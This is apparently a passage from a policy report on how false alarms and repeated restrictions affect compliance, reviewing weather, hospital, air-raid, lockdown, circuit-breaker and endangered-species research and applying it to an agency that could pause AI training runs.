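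A computer aid advised most participants whether to salt, using a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of these groups also saw the probability of a freeze, and a control group saw only a temperature forecast. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation, covers the experiment in detail and reports how far each group followed the advice. A compliance score of 1 means participants made the advised choice no more often than people who never saw the advice.

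| Threshold for advice to salt | Times the aid advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Participants complied less, trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions when the aid used the 10% threshold, which produced nine more false alarms than the 20% threshold. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn call this the first controlled evidence they know of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and that they describe the effect as moderate. Part of the effect may be good judgement. Salting at a 10%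 chance of a freeze wastes money in this game, so participants were right to ignore some of the advice.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on compliance, trust or decisions. Stating the probability at the 20% threshold increased compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. This favours probabilities over stricter thresholds, but the test of stricter thresholds was weak because the higher threshold reduced the false alarm ratio by only four percentage points. At 40%, the advice had no influence, probably because the aid missed most of the freezes.

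In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have found the low number reassuring, even though the possible loss justified salting. People could react the same way if an agency orders a pause because of a 5% chance of catastrophe.

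LeClerc suggests comparing a rare danger with its normal level, for example by saying that the odds of extreme cold are six times greater than on a typical winter night. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, the agency could say that the odds of danger are nine times greater for a flagged run than for an average one. Medical research has found that relative figures encourage precautions, sometimes unwarranted ones, so it would be fairer to publish the absolute probability as well.

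Stating how likely a danger is does not solve every problem with frequent alarms. Colcombe found, in a dissertation on automated alerts, that people with a more error-prone alarm performed worse on simultaneous tracking and memory tasks, even when the alerts were graded by likelihood. Repeated pauses could similarly distract a developer's safety staff from other work, however well the agency explains them.

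### The lasting effect of false alarms

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received 500 points, worth £5, which they would lose if the weather was extreme and they had no protection. They stated the most they would pay for protection, so the experimenters could detect declines too small to show up in a yes-or-no choice.

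Every participant saw a probability of extreme weather, and a warning if it was 60% or more. For the first nine seasons, a third of participants received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. False alarms occurred in 48% of seasons in the group with exaggerated forecasts, compared with 13% in the group with accurate ones. In the tenth season, all the forecasts were accurate, but participants didn't know this.

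| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning in season 10 | Average offer without a warning in season 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarms reduced the amount people would pay after a warning by about 8%. The effect size was 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The reduction was also smaller than the false alarms justified. In the exaggerating group, extreme weather followed a warning 42% of the time, against 75% in the accurate group. Participants who were indifferent to risk and relied only on this record would have offered about 160 points less than the accurate group, but the actual difference was 25 points.

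The stated probabilities may be one reason. People who had experienced many false alarms still offered more when the forecast probability was higher, and their offers rose as steeply as those in the accurate group. But every participant saw probabilities, so the experiment cannot show how much more they would have reacted to warnings without them. People in the exaggerating group also relied on probabilities that were inflated. A risk that was really 15% could appear as 60%, so an agency that overstated danger might keep its influence for some time.

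The damage from false alarms was small but lasting. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered offers in the tenth about as much as those in seasons seven to nine did. This is less encouraging than Sawada and colleagues' flood model, in which correct warnings rebuild trust. However, the experiment took only ten minutes on average, so it provides little evidence about recovery over months.

Missed alarms made people buy more protection afterward, whether or not a warning came, apparently because they concluded that the forecasts understated the risk. If the public reacted the same way to a missed danger in AI training, it might demand more pauses and trust an agency less when it said a model was safe.

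### Students and AI developers

Developers have much more at stake than these participants did. The largest loss in a round of Bolton and Katok's game was worth ten cents, and the average student earned $17 for the whole session. Someone deciding about ten cents may follow a rough habit such as probability matching. A company that could lose months of work would study each pause order, and it might respond more to the facts of the case than to the agency's overall record. It would also have a stronger reason to fight the order.

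The students knew only the forecast and the results of earlier rounds, whereas a developer has tested its own model and may know more about it than the agency does. A developer can also hire lawyers to challenge the order, and its government can defend the company. No player who paid for safety in these games fell behind a rival who refused, although the risk of falling behind is one of the main reasons to resist a pause.

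Most participants in the experiments soon learned whether a warning had been right, but pauses often won't provide such clear feedback. If developers and politicians counted every unconfirmed or removed danger as a false alarm, credibility could fall faster than in the laboratory. The experiments also used more reliable warnings than a pause agency might manage. Even Bliss's least reliable alarms were true 25% of the time, compared with 16% of the pauses in the earlier example.

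Ministers and voters probably resemble the students more than developers do. Most of them cannot test a model themselves, so they must judge an order by what the agency tells them and how earlier pauses turned out. They are therefore the people a published probability is most likely to help.

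## Field studies of public warnings and hospital alarms

People who ignore a siren or a hospital monitor risk lives, so the stakes in studies of real alarms are closer to those of a pause order than the cents or points that participants risked in the experiments. But these studies provide weaker evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can't randomly assign more false alarms to some towns or patients. For example, a county with many false tornado warnings may also have flimsier houses, which would raise its death toll even if everyone heeded the sirens.

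### Tornado warnings in the United States

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three in four of its tornado warnings are false by this definition, which is close to the 84% in the earlier example of a pause agency. Three studies have conflicting results on whether these false alarms make people less safe or less responsive to warnings.

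In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. When an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes there killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. But casualty records don't show who took shelter, so they could only infer that people had stopped heeding warnings.

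For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. Where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Residents seemed unaware of the ratio. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms on a ten-point scale, 65% chose one of the two lowest scores, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. These scores did not predict what people did. The result should be read with caution, as Trainor and colleagues urge. Each county had only one actual ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different values, and only 11% of the households they tried took part.

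*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) is an online survey of about 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. It found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The true figure for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates were uncorrelated with it. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who shelter remember the times when nothing happened.

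| | Simmons and Sutter | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths and injuries in tornadoes | Action reported within a month | Action reported after a past warning |
| Measure of false alarms | Ratios for several areas and periods | County ratio over three years | County ratio over five years |
| Result when the ratio is higher | 12–29% more deaths per standard deviation | 18% lower odds of acting per ten points | 3–6% higher odds of acting per ten points, not statistically significant |

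The findings probably differ partly because the studies counted different things as a response. Lim and colleagues counted collecting supplies as well as going to a safe place. In the telephone survey, the effect on sheltering was about twice as large as the effect on action of any kind, so a survey that asks only about action in general can miss a decline in sheltering, which is what saves lives. Casualties also depend on how quickly and how well people shelter, which neither survey measured.

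The southeastern ratios were also imprecise. The average county had fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so one more confirmed tornado would change its ratio by about eight percentage points. For roughly 30% of respondents, every local warning had been false. A real effect would be hard to detect with such a rough measure and so little variation.

Survey respondents in the Southeast were often glad when a tornado warning proved false. They reported much more relief and gratitude afterward than during the warning, and no more anger. When asked how false alarms affected them, 58% said they became more likely to follow future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess them. A developer would probably be less forgiving of a needless pause, because a tornado warning takes very little of a household's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*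 estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, which is less than an hour per person.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Ukrainians received alerts far more often. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 local alerts between March and September 2022. They used anonymised location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how far people moved in the half hour after each alert. Movement rose sharply after alerts during the first four months, but much less from July to September.

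This need not mean that people were ignoring the alerts, so the researchers tested other explanations. One was that people were sheltering in basements instead of running to distant shelters. However, phones' altitude fell after alerts in the spring and hardly changed by late summer, so fewer people were going underground too. Another was that people were staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, but the response declined almost identically among people who were away from home or already travelling.

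Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested whether people responded less because they had learned that many alerts were false. The response declined about as much in places where the false alarm rate over the previous two weeks was above the median as in places where it was below. Time recently spent under alert had little effect in March and April, but in later months the response was weaker where alerts had taken up more of the previous three weeks.

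As defined earlier, this is alarm fatigue, not a cry-wolf effect. The evidence is good but incomplete. Even the places with fewer false alarms may have had many, so the comparison can't show how people would have responded if every alert had been true. People may also have grown used to the war itself, which is hard to separate from growing tired of alerts.

Alerts still prevented an estimated 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of those that occurred. They could have prevented a further 8% to 15% of the casualties in the later months if people had kept responding as strongly as they did at first. These estimates suggest that fatigue led to additional deaths but left most of the system's benefit intact. Both estimates rely on the link between movement and casualties early in the war, adjusted for later changes in the fighting.

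The fatigue was also partly reversible. Around occasions such as Independence Day, the government sent special nationwide alerts about credible intelligence of Russian operations. People then responded about 50% more strongly to local alerts than to other similar alerts in the same period. A pause agency might regain attention by explaining why a particular order is unusually serious, but this would probably not work if it did so for every order.

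For pauses, this kind of fatigue is a separate problem from false alarms. An agency that ordered only justified pauses could still wear down support if it kept a developer under restrictions for much of the year. Better tests would reduce this fatigue only if they also led to fewer or shorter pauses.

### Hurricanes, floods and air traffic

The evidence of harm is weaker where alarms are less frequent. According to Trainor and colleagues, Dow and Cutter (1998) found that false alarms about hurricanes did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate in later storms. This matters because evacuating disrupts a household much more than spending a few minutes in the basement. Forecasters still worry about false alarms. Mackie writes in a briefing note that before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the National Weather Service asked people who thought the storm was exaggerated to "err on the side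 of caution".

After a disaster, officials may blame alarm fatigue without much evidence. In October 2018, flash floods killed 15 people in the Aude department of southern France. The authorities first issued an orange alert, the second-highest level, and raised it to red only after several towns had flooded. *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) quotes an interior ministry representative who said that forecasters used orange so often that people no longer took it into account. But the department had received only three orange alerts for rain and floods that year. The last, a few days earlier, was a reason for more caution, because the rain had already soaked the ground.

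Air traffic controllers are professionals who can check an alarm for themselves. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined almost 500 automated alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly, and there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. AI developers can also examine their own models, but they have a commercial reason to conclude that the models are safe, whereas controllers want to find every real conflict.

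### Hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even brushing one's teeth can set off a false alarm. Many true alarms were also of little use. Of 168 that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

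Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly after exposure to nonactionable alarms, meaning alarms that required no treatment or consultation. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital and timed how long a nurse took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows the response times estimated by their statistical model.

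| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times in the highest group were double those in the lowest group on the ward and triple in intensive care. Both higher groups were clearly slower than the lowest, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

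In intensive care, about 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% required action, so most of the needless alarms came from accurate readings. Similarly, an agency could pause training after correctly detecting a capability that then turned out to be harmless. The developer would lose time even though it had no reason to dispute the test.

The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours is probably busy, and may also have good reason to think the next alarm is another loose sensor. A larger study at the same hospital, published in 2017, supports this more favourable reading. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses there responded in less than a minute on average to the alarms that required action. They could apparently often tell which alarms mattered, so a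 slow average response across all alarms does not necessarily mean a slow response to emergencies.

It is also unclear how long alarm fatigue lasts. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) reports a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. This would fit with the effect mostly wearing off between shifts, but such a small survey could easily miss a moderate difference. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out.

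### Removing needless alarms

There is little direct evidence that removing some needless alarms helps people respond faster, though it should if such alarms slow them down. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. The team switched off ten types of alert, including several for irregular heartbeats, delayed the low-oxygen alarm by ten seconds, and trained the nurses. These steps were, in the words of the paper's full title, "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue". The team compared alarm rates and nurses' attitudes before and after the changes, so the study does not establish whether nurses responded faster or patients were safer.

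Training staff to handle alarms may improve their responses even if the number of alarms stays the same. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received an alarm-handling manual and to 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the units may explain part of the improvement.

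A short delay before alarms sound could eliminate many of them with little harm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. If the monitors had waited 30 seconds before sounding, nurses would have heard only about one in eight alarms, but they would have learned of every lasting problem 30 seconds later. A pause agency could similarly repeat a failed test before it issues an order. Repeating the test would catch random errors but not those that recur every time, and waiting would be a mistake when the danger is immediate.

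The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that American forecasters raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings nationwide, and that they were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms has merit, because tornadoes are more likely to kill people where the false alarm rate is high.

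However, Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that a higher threshold brings little net benefit. In their data, false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives by trading detection for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Lowering the false alarm ratio is clearly valuable if forecasters can do so without missing more storms. They estimate that the decline in the national ratio during their study period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game favoured better detectors for much the same reason.

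### Explaining what went wrong

The National Weather Service has no official procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why, so people find their own explanations. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about an event that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them thought that forecasters had lied. An agency that lifted a pause in AI training without explanation could expect a similar split, with the developer and its supporters believing that the pause had lacked good cause.

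Mackie's advice to explain false alarms fits Breznitz's experiments, but these field studies don't test it directly, because none compares false alarms that officials explained with ones they didn't. The nearest evidence, from the telephone survey, suggests that explanations may not help, since people who thought false alarms were unjustified were no less likely to take protective action than those who thought them reasonable. But the survey measured people's general opinion of false alarms, not the effect of explaining a particular one.

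Explanations for false alarms should be easier to believe when the danger was visible. A hurricane that veers out to sea is a near miss that residents can follow on television. In January 2018, by contrast, Hawaii's authorities sent a missile alert to phones when there was no missile. The error left some people with lasting symptoms of traumatic stress. Most dangers in AI training would be less visible than a hurricane, so outsiders might mistake a near miss for an error unless the agency published evidence.

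Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, writes that the boy in the original fable was telling the truth. A wolf came each time, but the villagers made so much noise that it fled before they saw it, and they eventually concluded that there was no wolf. An agency faces the same problem when a pause removes a danger. To show that the danger had existed, it would need test results from before and after the fix.

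### Comparison with the laboratory

Field results range from roughly the effect found in the laboratory to no effect. If residents matched their response rate to the share of warnings that were true, as most of Bliss's students did, a rise in the false alarm ratio from 70% to 80% would reduce their response rate from 30% to 20%, lowering the odds of a response by 42%. The telephone survey found a similar reduction of 39% in the odds of sheltering. The online surveys in the Southeast and the hurricane study found no reduction.

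The frequency of alarms explains much of this range. The clearest declines occurred among nurses who heard dozens of alarms in two hours and Ukrainians who lived under alerts for months. Southeastern counties averaged only two or three tornado warnings a year, and evidence of a cry-wolf effect at such low frequencies is mixed. The laboratory games resemble the hospital ward more closely, since Bolton and Katok's students played 100 rounds in one session. Two or three false pauses spread over a year may therefore do less harm than the experiments indicate.

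But the time spent under pauses may matter more than the number of pauses. In Ukraine, people responded less to alerts the more time they had spent under them. A developer that receives three pause orders a year, each lasting a month, spends a quarter of the year under restrictions. Officials and journalists would also hear about every pause in the industry, so they could tire of pauses before any single developer had received many.

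The burden of responding probably matters too, although the evidence is less consistent. Intensive care nurses spend about 35% of their working time responding to alarms, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), whereas responding to a tornado warning takes a few minutes. This difference fits the stronger effect in hospitals. Hurricane evacuations are an exception, because they are expensive but false alarms did not significantly reduce them. Perhaps people accept a heavy burden when it is rare and they can see the storm for themselves. None of these studies covers a response that is burdensome, repeated and aimed at a danger that is hard to see, as serial pauses would be.

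Most people in these studies also faced no penalty for ignoring an alarm. Residents could stay in bed during a tornado warning, and Ukrainians could stay in the street during an alert. Pandemic lockdowns are closer to pause orders in this respect, because governments enforced them and people who had lost patience could break the rules or vote against the politicians who imposed them.

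## Evasion and political backlash under repeated restrictions

### Falling compliance with lockdowns

In 2020 most governments ordered people to keep their distance from one another, eased the orders when infections fell and imposed them again when infections rose. The danger was real throughout, so false alarms can't explain why people complied less as the year went on.

*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) measured this decline up to December 2020. It combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile-phone data on movement in 124 countries, and adjusted for how strict the rules were at the time. A drop in the table therefore means people adhered less than they had under equally strict rules in the first month.

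| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |

The declines in distancing were moderate, from a starting point of about 4.2 on a five-point scale, and they partly reversed later in the year. Mask wearing kept rising.

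The obvious explanation is that staying away from friends and work is harder than wearing a mask. Financial hardship does not seem to be the main reason, because compliance would then have fallen most in poor countries, yet visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones. Declining fear of the virus may explain part of the change, but most of the decline in compliance remained after Petherick and colleagues adjusted for death rates and internet searches about Covid. They had no good data on enforcement, and they do not claim to have identified the cause.

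Their results on trust are surprising given the formal models, in which people comply because they believe the authority. Among 50 countries with suitable data, compliance fell about as fast where people trusted their institutions as where they didn't. Trust in other people mattered more. After six to seven months, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen 15.5 points more in countries where people distrusted one another. One possible reason is that people resent a sacrifice they think others are avoiding. A developer under a pause order would also worry that its rivals were avoiding the pause.

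Other studies reached different conclusions about how much people tired of the rules. In an experiment with 1,584 people, reported in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, inducing pandemic fatigue reduced people's intention to follow health advice. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which people were less willing to accept longer lockdowns, while a lockdown's extent and flexibility made little difference. But *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, which followed 20,475 Dutch residents from December 2020 to March 2022, found mostly stable compliance. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy.

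If people comply less, lockdowns should also save fewer lives. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, tested this with data from 152 countries. They counted a country as under strict lockdown when it scored at least 70 on a strictness index from 0 to 100. In their model, the effect of tightening the rules is *β* + *γT*, where *T* is the number of days the country has already spent under strict lockdown. If *γT* offsets part of *β*, the same measure achieves less each time a government returns to it.

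On average, tightening the rules by one standard deviation cut deaths by up to 75% compared with the level projected without it. After 120 days of strict lockdown, the effect on deaths was significantly weaker, but the effects on the virus's rate of spread and on commuting were not significantly different.

Disobedience therefore explains at most part of the decline in lockdowns' effect. Even when people did travel less, this prevented fewer deaths after 120 days than before. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people had relaxed other precautions, such as masks, or that better testing and treatment had left fewer deaths for lockdowns to prevent. Petherick and colleagues found that mask wearing rose, which counts against the first explanation.

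The 120 days did not have to be consecutive. A country that spent four separate months under lockdown counts the same as one that spent four months in a row, so the study can't show whether a break between lockdowns restores compliance. This matters for AI pauses because a cooling-off period between them would help with compliance only if a break restores it.

### The magnet effect in stock markets

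People can also respond to an order before it is issued. Under rules known as circuit breakers, stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage in a day. The halt is meant to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. Traders have long suspected that circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they approach the threshold because investors hurry to sell before trading stops.

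Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this could happen even in a market that otherwise works perfectly:

1. Some investors are more optimistic than others about future dividends, and they borrow money to buy more shares. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by their wealth.
2. During a halt nobody can trade. An optimist who still owed money could go bankrupt before the market reopened, so optimists must give up their borrowing before it closes.
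3. To do so they have to sell shares, and the price must fall until pessimists are willing to hold them. At the moment of the halt, the price reflects only the pessimists' valuation.
4. Optimists foresee this and begin selling as the price nears the threshold. Their sales make the price more volatile and a halt more likely.

The effect is stronger when pessimists hold little of the wealth. Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $80. If pessimists have 10% of the wealth, the normal price is about $98 and a halt would lower it by $18. If they have half the wealth, the normal price is about $90 and the drop would be $10.

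China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It hit both again on January 7, when the second fall took one minute, according to DW, and the session lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

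Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the regulator saying that the circuit breaker had done more harm than good but was not the main cause of the slump. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, notes that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Investors may have been selling ahead of the ban's expiry as well as a trading halt.

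The thresholds were also too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT reports that the rule would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer. Even that figure may be too low, because it comes from a period when traders did not have to worry about halts. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on such data can badly underestimate how often a new rule will stop the market. An AI agency could likewise underestimate how often it would pause training if it relied on data from runs that took place before it had the power to do so.

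Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) added an empirical test to the published version of the paper, using trades in American stock futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market came closer to a halt, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and trading increased, much as the model predicts.

Exchange operators dispute that circuit breakers have a magnet effect, in which the threshold for a halt attracts prices. The American circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found no evidence of the effect at 7% or at the next threshold, 13%. The index kept falling after every halt but never reached 13%, which suggested to the group that neither threshold was attracting prices.

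This is weak evidence, because the model is about how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they settle afterward. Three of the four halts also came within five minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. Researchers at WFE, an industry body for exchanges, looked more directly at trading just before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades.

The design of the rule may explain part of the disagreement. China's second threshold was only two percentage points below its first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. The United States had a similar arrangement in October 1997, when a fall of 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the market reached the second threshold and closed early. The working group reports that the closely spaced thresholds and the prospect of an early closure may have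 added to the selling. By 2020 the US thresholds were further apart, and each of the first two brought only a 15-minute halt.

Investors therefore seem to have more reason to rush before an imminent long closure than before a brief interruption. A pause in AI training that can last indefinitely, as in the MIRI draft, would give developers more reason to act early than one with a known end date.

### Logging before the woodpeckers arrive

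American landowners have faced a similar choice under the Endangered Species Act. The act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species, but exempts suitable land that the species does not yet occupy. An owner who fears that a protected animal will arrive can legally make the land unsuitable for it first.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied this kind of evasion by landowners in the pine forests of North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres meant giving up timber worth between $30,000 and $200,000. An owner could avoid these restrictions by cutting the trees before they were old enough for the woodpeckers to nest in.

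Lueck and Michael examined more than 1,000 forest plots between 1984 and 1990. The closer a plot was to existing woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to harvest it, and the younger the trees were at harvest. All the plots were potential woodpecker habitat, and no other endangered species complicated the comparison, so distance is a fairly good measure of each owner's risk of legal restrictions.

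The incentive is simple. Let *g* be the probability that the restriction arrives, *R* what it would cost the owner, and *E* the extra cost of acting early. Acting early pays when

*gR* > *E*.

An owner with a 10% chance of losing $200,000 would accept a loss of up to $20,000 from cutting the trees too soon, whether or not the woodpeckers need protection.

Property developers seem to respond the same way. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found that building accelerated after events likely to make habitat owners fear new rules. Their preferred estimate is that owners developed their land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. Habitat also lost value when the authorities published a map of it.

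Expected rules can also have the opposite effect. Langpap and Wu (2017), in *Thresholds, Perverse Incentives, and Preemptive Conservation of Endangered Species*, model owners who may either destroy habitat or protect it voluntarily before the government lists a species. Protection makes sense for owners if it can prevent the listing and the costly rules that come with it. The government took a related approach to the woodpecker with its 1995 Safe Harbor program. Owners agreed to protect the colonies they already had, and in return the government promised not to add restrictions if more birds arrived.

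### How a developer might prepare for a pause

An AI developer that expects a pause faces the same inequality. Suppose a pause would cost it $100 million. At the earlier example's 10% false positive rate, the developer of a safe model would pay up to $10 million to avoid one test, and up to $41 million to avoid five independent tests, which together carry a 41% chance of a needless pause.

A developer's simplest response to the threat of a pause is to rush to finish a training run before the next evaluation. It then keeps the trained weights whatever the agency decides later, just as a landowner keeps the money from timber already cut. Rushing is probably legal under most rules, but it leaves less time for the developer's own safety checks, so the threat of a pause could make training more dangerous.

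Developers could also stockpile chips and use them after a pause to train faster and make up for lost time, which would reduce the delay the agency had achieved. A stockpile of finished models would let a company keep selling new products while its training was on hold. The pause would then cost the company less, and the company might be less inclined to fight the order.

Developers have an incentive to split or relabel runs when the rules treat some kinds of training more leniently than others. A compute threshold gives them a reason to prefer several small runs to a large one, and an exemption for refining existing models would give them a reason to describe new training as refinement. The MIRI draft reduces the incentive to relabel by counting post-training as a training run. Even honest developers might reorganise their work to fit such rules, leaving the agency with fewer large runs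 to examine and more small ones.

A developer pays only once to move to another country, but the move may let it escape several pauses. If a move costs *M* and avoids *n* future pauses that would each cost *R*, the move saves money when *nR* > *M*. A developer that could move for $1 billion would not do so to avoid a single $100 million pause, but it would if it expected more than ten. Repeated pauses therefore give developers more reason to relocate than a single pause does. Large data centres are hard to move, though, and a treaty with many members would leave few places to go.

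The false-alarm rate determines how likely a developer with a safe model is to face a pause. Better tests would lower *g* for these developers, giving them less reason to evade, while leaving it high for developers with dangerous models. Shorter pauses would reduce *R* for both groups.

The comparison with forestry has limits. Thousands of landowners could cut down trees without anyone asking why, whereas only a few companies can afford frontier training, and inspectors could watch all of them. But a developer has more at stake than a landowner with 200 acres of pine. A promise like Safe Harbor would also be riskier for AI, because an agency that guaranteed a cooperative developer no further pauses might later discover a serious danger in that developer's model.

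### Limits on the emergency powers of American governors

People who can't avoid a restriction may try to take away the legal power to impose it. In the United States, governors issued most of the Covid closure orders under emergency laws written mainly for short disasters such as floods. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws weakening public health powers by September 2021.

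Pennsylvania voters amended their state's constitution after Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, had renewed an emergency declaration four times. He first declared the emergency in March 2020, and state law let him renew it every 90 days without limit. In June 2020, six days after the first renewal, the Republican legislature voted to end the emergency. The state's Supreme Court ruled in July that the resolution needed the governor's signature, so lawmakers could overcome a veto only with a two-thirds majority.

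Lawmakers instead used constitutional amendments, which do not require the governor's signature in Pennsylvania. In May 2021 a narrow majority of voters approved two. One lets the legislature end an emergency by a simple majority. The other ends every emergency after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and prevents the governor from declaring a new one on "the same or substantially similar facts" without the legislature's approval.

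The legislature ended the Covid emergency the following month. The governor can still act alone for the first 21 days of a disaster. The change also affected a separate emergency over opioid addiction, which Wolf had declared in 2018 and renewed many times. It lapsed in August 2021 when lawmakers did not extend it. The health department kept its ordinary powers to control disease, but these proved narrower than it had assumed when the state Supreme Court struck down the department's order requiring masks in schools that December.

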